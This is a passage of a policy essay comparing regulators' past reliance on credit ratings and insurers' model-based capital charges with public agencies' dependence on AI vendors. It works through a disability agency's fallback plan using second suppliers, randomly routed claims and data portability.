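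In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) accuses regulators of thwarting Congress "at every turn" and warns policymakers in other fields that reliance on private judges is difficult to undo. Soroushian's account is much more favorable, finding that regulators had rewritten most of their rating-based rules by April 2016. Both accounts can be right, because a regulator can rewrite a rule without changing what anyone does.

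The agencies' survival is awkward for Partnoy's theory, though. If issuers had bought ratings only for the regulatory license, sales should have fallen as the licenses disappeared. Instead, Moody's revenue rose from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015. Low interest rates probably explain part of the rise, because companies sold many bonds, and some licenses survived. But investors also seem to have found ratings useful for ordinary company debt. A public body that wants to stop using a private judge therefore has to replace the useful part of the judge's work.

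### How insurance regulators changed judges

State insurance regulators did replace the rating agencies for one class of bonds. By mid-2009, the agencies had downgraded nearly 70% of originally AAA-rated mortgage securities to speculative grades. Under the existing rules, life insurers' capital charges for these securities would have risen from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion, according to the NAIC's *Structured Securities Project*. Insurers complained that the agencies now undervalued the bonds, and in November the NAIC chose the investment manager PIMCO to reassess them, PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reported. PIMCO's model covered about 22,000 securities backed by home loans. BlackRock, another investment manager, began modeling those backed by loans on commercial buildings in 2010 and took over both kinds in 2015.

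The new system compares what an insurer says a bond is worth with what the model expects it to repay:

capital charge ≈ (value on the insurer's books − expected repayment) ÷ value on the insurer's books

*Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) gives the example of a bond with a modeled expected loss of 43% of face value. If the face value is $1 million, the expected repayment is $570,000. An insurer that has already written the bond down to $600,000 would get a capital charge of about 5%, which the regulators' scale rounds to 4.6%, or $27,600. A life insurer that still values the bond at $900,000 would get a charge of 30%, or $270,000.

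It is fair to require less capital from the insurer that has already taken its loss. But capital is supposed to cover unexpected losses, and this formula covers roughly the expected ones. If housing got worse and the bond repaid only $400,000, the first insurer would lose $200,000 and have $27,600 of capital to cover the loss.

Insurers already carried most mortgage securities on their books at low values, so the capital charges on them almost disappeared. Becker and Opp (2013) calculated in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking* that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for these securities, instead of $19.36 billion under the old system. Insurers also took more risk. Speculative bonds rose from 22% of their mortgage securities in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while the share among their other bonds stayed at about 5%. This was mainly because insurers stopped selling mortgage securities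 after downgrades but kept selling other downgraded bonds.

There is a good case for part of this. If every insurer had sold at once in 2009, prices would have fallen further, as they did when banks sold in 2007. Many of these bonds later recovered, so insurers that kept them probably did well. Becker and colleagues reply that regulators also extended the relief to newly bought securities, which was not necessary to prevent forced sales. Large life insurers gained the most, which fits lobbying, although the economists do not treat this as proof.

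The new arrangement was better than the old one in some ways. The regulators bought the assessments themselves and decided which economic scenarios to model each year. PIMCO and BlackRock invest in the same kinds of bonds, which is a conflict of interest, but Becker and colleagues looked for signs of it in the firms' assessments and found none. From the end of 2015, however, one company's model determined the charges for the whole class.

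The switch to a new evaluator also came when the old one had become expensive for the industry. A disability agency might similarly drop a vendor because its model approved too many claims, and call the decision a technical upgrade. The agency should therefore test a replacement the same way it tested the first model, and publish the expected effect on refusals before switching.

### Leaving Claude, and losing a model

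US agencies had to leave a vendor suddenly when President Trump ordered them to stop using Claude on February 27, 2026. Offices that used it mainly as a chatbot switched within days. The State Department moved its internal assistant to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was almost a year old and had been removed from ChatGPT two weeks earlier. The health department directed its staff to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

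The Pentagon could not move as fast because contractors had built Claude into military systems, and it had long been the only leading model on the classified networks. Trump allowed six months for the change, and an internal memo in early March set a 180-day limit and let commanders request exemptions for critical work that had no alternative. Military users told Reuters that month that they were reluctant to give Claude up, and one contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying replacements could take 12 to 18 months. A court blocked the government-wide order on March 26, after the ban had lasted a month, but some civilian offices had already changed models.

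No well-known study has measured what the withdrawal cost or whether the replacement models did worse work. The withdrawal does show that the difficulty of switching depends on how much an office has built around the model. A disability agency that connects a model to its case files, letters and appeals is more like the Pentagon than the State Department in this respect.

Vendors also withdraw models for their own reasons. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025, announced in April that it would withdraw the model, and switched it off in July. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, with about ten weeks' notice. That November, Anthropic promised to preserve the models it had released for as long as the company exists. The promise is useful for researchers but doesn't let customers keep running a retired model.

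Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, which would be tight for the disability agency. Repeating its 2,000-file trial with a new model would take about 2,400 hours, because examiners decide half the files unaided. An office with just enough examiners to approve drafts would have to stop all other work for nearly three weeks. The contract should require a year's notice, or as much as the agency can get.

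### Public and open models

A state could avoid this problem by using a model that nobody can withdraw. Some companies publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run that version for as long as they like. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, but the strongest models of this kind have come mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Several US states have banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, so a Chinese model would be hard to defend even if the agency ran it on its own computers and sent no data to China.

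Running an open model removes the vendor's control over supply, but the model still reflects the company's tuning. Some public and nonprofit projects go further. In September 2025, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model whose weights, training data and methods are all open. The wider Swiss program began with more than 20 million Swiss francs and over 10 million hours of computing on specialized chips. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to a similar project led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. These budgets are tiny compared with those of the leading companies, and Apertus was well behind their best models at release.

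Public ownership also raises the same worry about conflicts of interest as a public rating agency, since a government that pays benefits would be tuning the model used to judge claims. If the model is open, outsiders can at least run the same version and test it for bias.

The cost per claim depends mainly on how many claims the model handles. If the agency rents two servers with eight chips each, at $2.50 an hour per chip, it would pay about $350,000 a year. Two engineers to run them might cost another $400,000. At 100,000 claims a year, the total is $7.50 a claim, well below the vendor's $20. But the vendor's fee also covers support, security and updates, which the two engineers would struggle to match.

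Accuracy matters more than the fee. If an open model gets two more claims in a hundred wrong than the vendor's model, it would add about 170 errors during a month as a backup, but 2,000 a year as the main system. Open models are therefore better as backups than as main systems for now, and ten states could share one for $75,000 each. They would also share its faults, which is more acceptable in a backup than in a model that all ten use every day.

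### The disability agency's way out

The agency's main risk is that it will keep only the staff it needs while using the model. With the model, examiners spend 24 minutes on a claim, so 100,000 claims take 40,000 hours, the work of about 21 examiners. At two hours a claim without the model, the same work would take 200,000 hours and about 107 examiners. Once the agency has let 86 examiners go, it cannot leave the vendor at short notice, even if its contract allows it.

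Keeping all 107 would be wasteful. Instead, the agency can send 5% of claims (5,000 a year) by other routes from the first day. A computer assigns them at random, because staff would be tempted to pick the easy ones.

| Route | Claims a year | Hours per claim | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main vendor's model drafts, examiner decides | 95,000 | 0.4 | 38,000 |
| Another supplier's model drafts, examiner decides | 3,000 | 0.4 | 1,200 |
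| Examiner decides alone | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 43,200 |

This takes 3,200 more hours than using one model for everything, or the work of nearly two extra examiners. If each examiner costs the state $110,000 a year and the other supplier also charges $20 a claim, the arrangement costs about $250,000, an eighth of the main vendor's fee.

Each examiner would decide around 87 claims a year alone, or nearly two a week, which should be enough to stay in practice. The agency could also use these decisions to keep checking the model. If examiners working alone refuse 60% of their 2,000 claims, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, so the agency could notice within a year if the main model's refusal rate was four points higher. The 2,000 claims would also provide the fresh files needed for the re-run test.

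Some claimants will reasonably object to being assigned a route by lottery, because the same file may get a different answer by another route. But without the other routes, the agency would not know that the answers differ. It should tell claimants about the lottery, give everyone the same right of appeal, and end any route that senior examiners find worse.

The 5% does not give the agency enough people to work without any model. If every draft stopped, its 23 examiners could decide about 1,800 of the 8,300 claims that arrive each month, so the backlog would grow by about 6,500 a month. The agency would then depend on how quickly the other supplier could take over.

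| Time to switch | Claims waiting | Time to clear them with 10% overtime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6,500 | About 7 months |
| 9 months | 59,000 | More than 5 years |

Nine months is a reasonable guess for how long an agency needs to write a tender, choose a supplier, connect the new model to its files and test it. An agency that already has a second supplier has done most of this work. The second contract should fix a price for all 100,000 claims in advance, because a supplier that knows the agency is desperate can charge much more.

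The agency also needs to be able to keep its work if it leaves the vendor. Every month it should copy the drafts, the examiners' changes, its own instructions and its test files to a system it controls, in a format that other software can read. The White House budget office's 2025 guidance on buying AI tells federal agencies to ask for data and model portability. Instructions written for one model often work less well on another, so the agency should keep a separate, tested set for the second model. It can't take the vendor's tuned model, but with a good collection of decided files it could test any replacement quickly.

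The agency should publish its fallback plan before it needs it. In the plan, it would set out whose claims go first if they pile up, for example those of people who are terminally ill or have no income. It would also promise that no draft will become a decision until someone has read it, and that nobody already receiving payments will lose them because of the delay. It could list retired examiners willing to return for a few months. Once a year, the agency should switch the main model off for a day without warning the office, to test whether the plan works.

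Finally, permission to use the model should expire after two years unless a named official renews it and publishes the reasons and the results from all the routes. A deadline alone would not be enough. Congress gave agencies one year to replace credit ratings, but the SEC took five years to change its money market rule because it had no substitute ready. Officials will also renew almost any model if the office would otherwise have to stop work. So if nobody renews the permission, it should run out gradually, with the main vendor's share of claims falling by ten percentage points a month and the second supplier's rising by the same amount. If the second supplier's model is worse, the agency will find out while that model is handling only a small share of claims.
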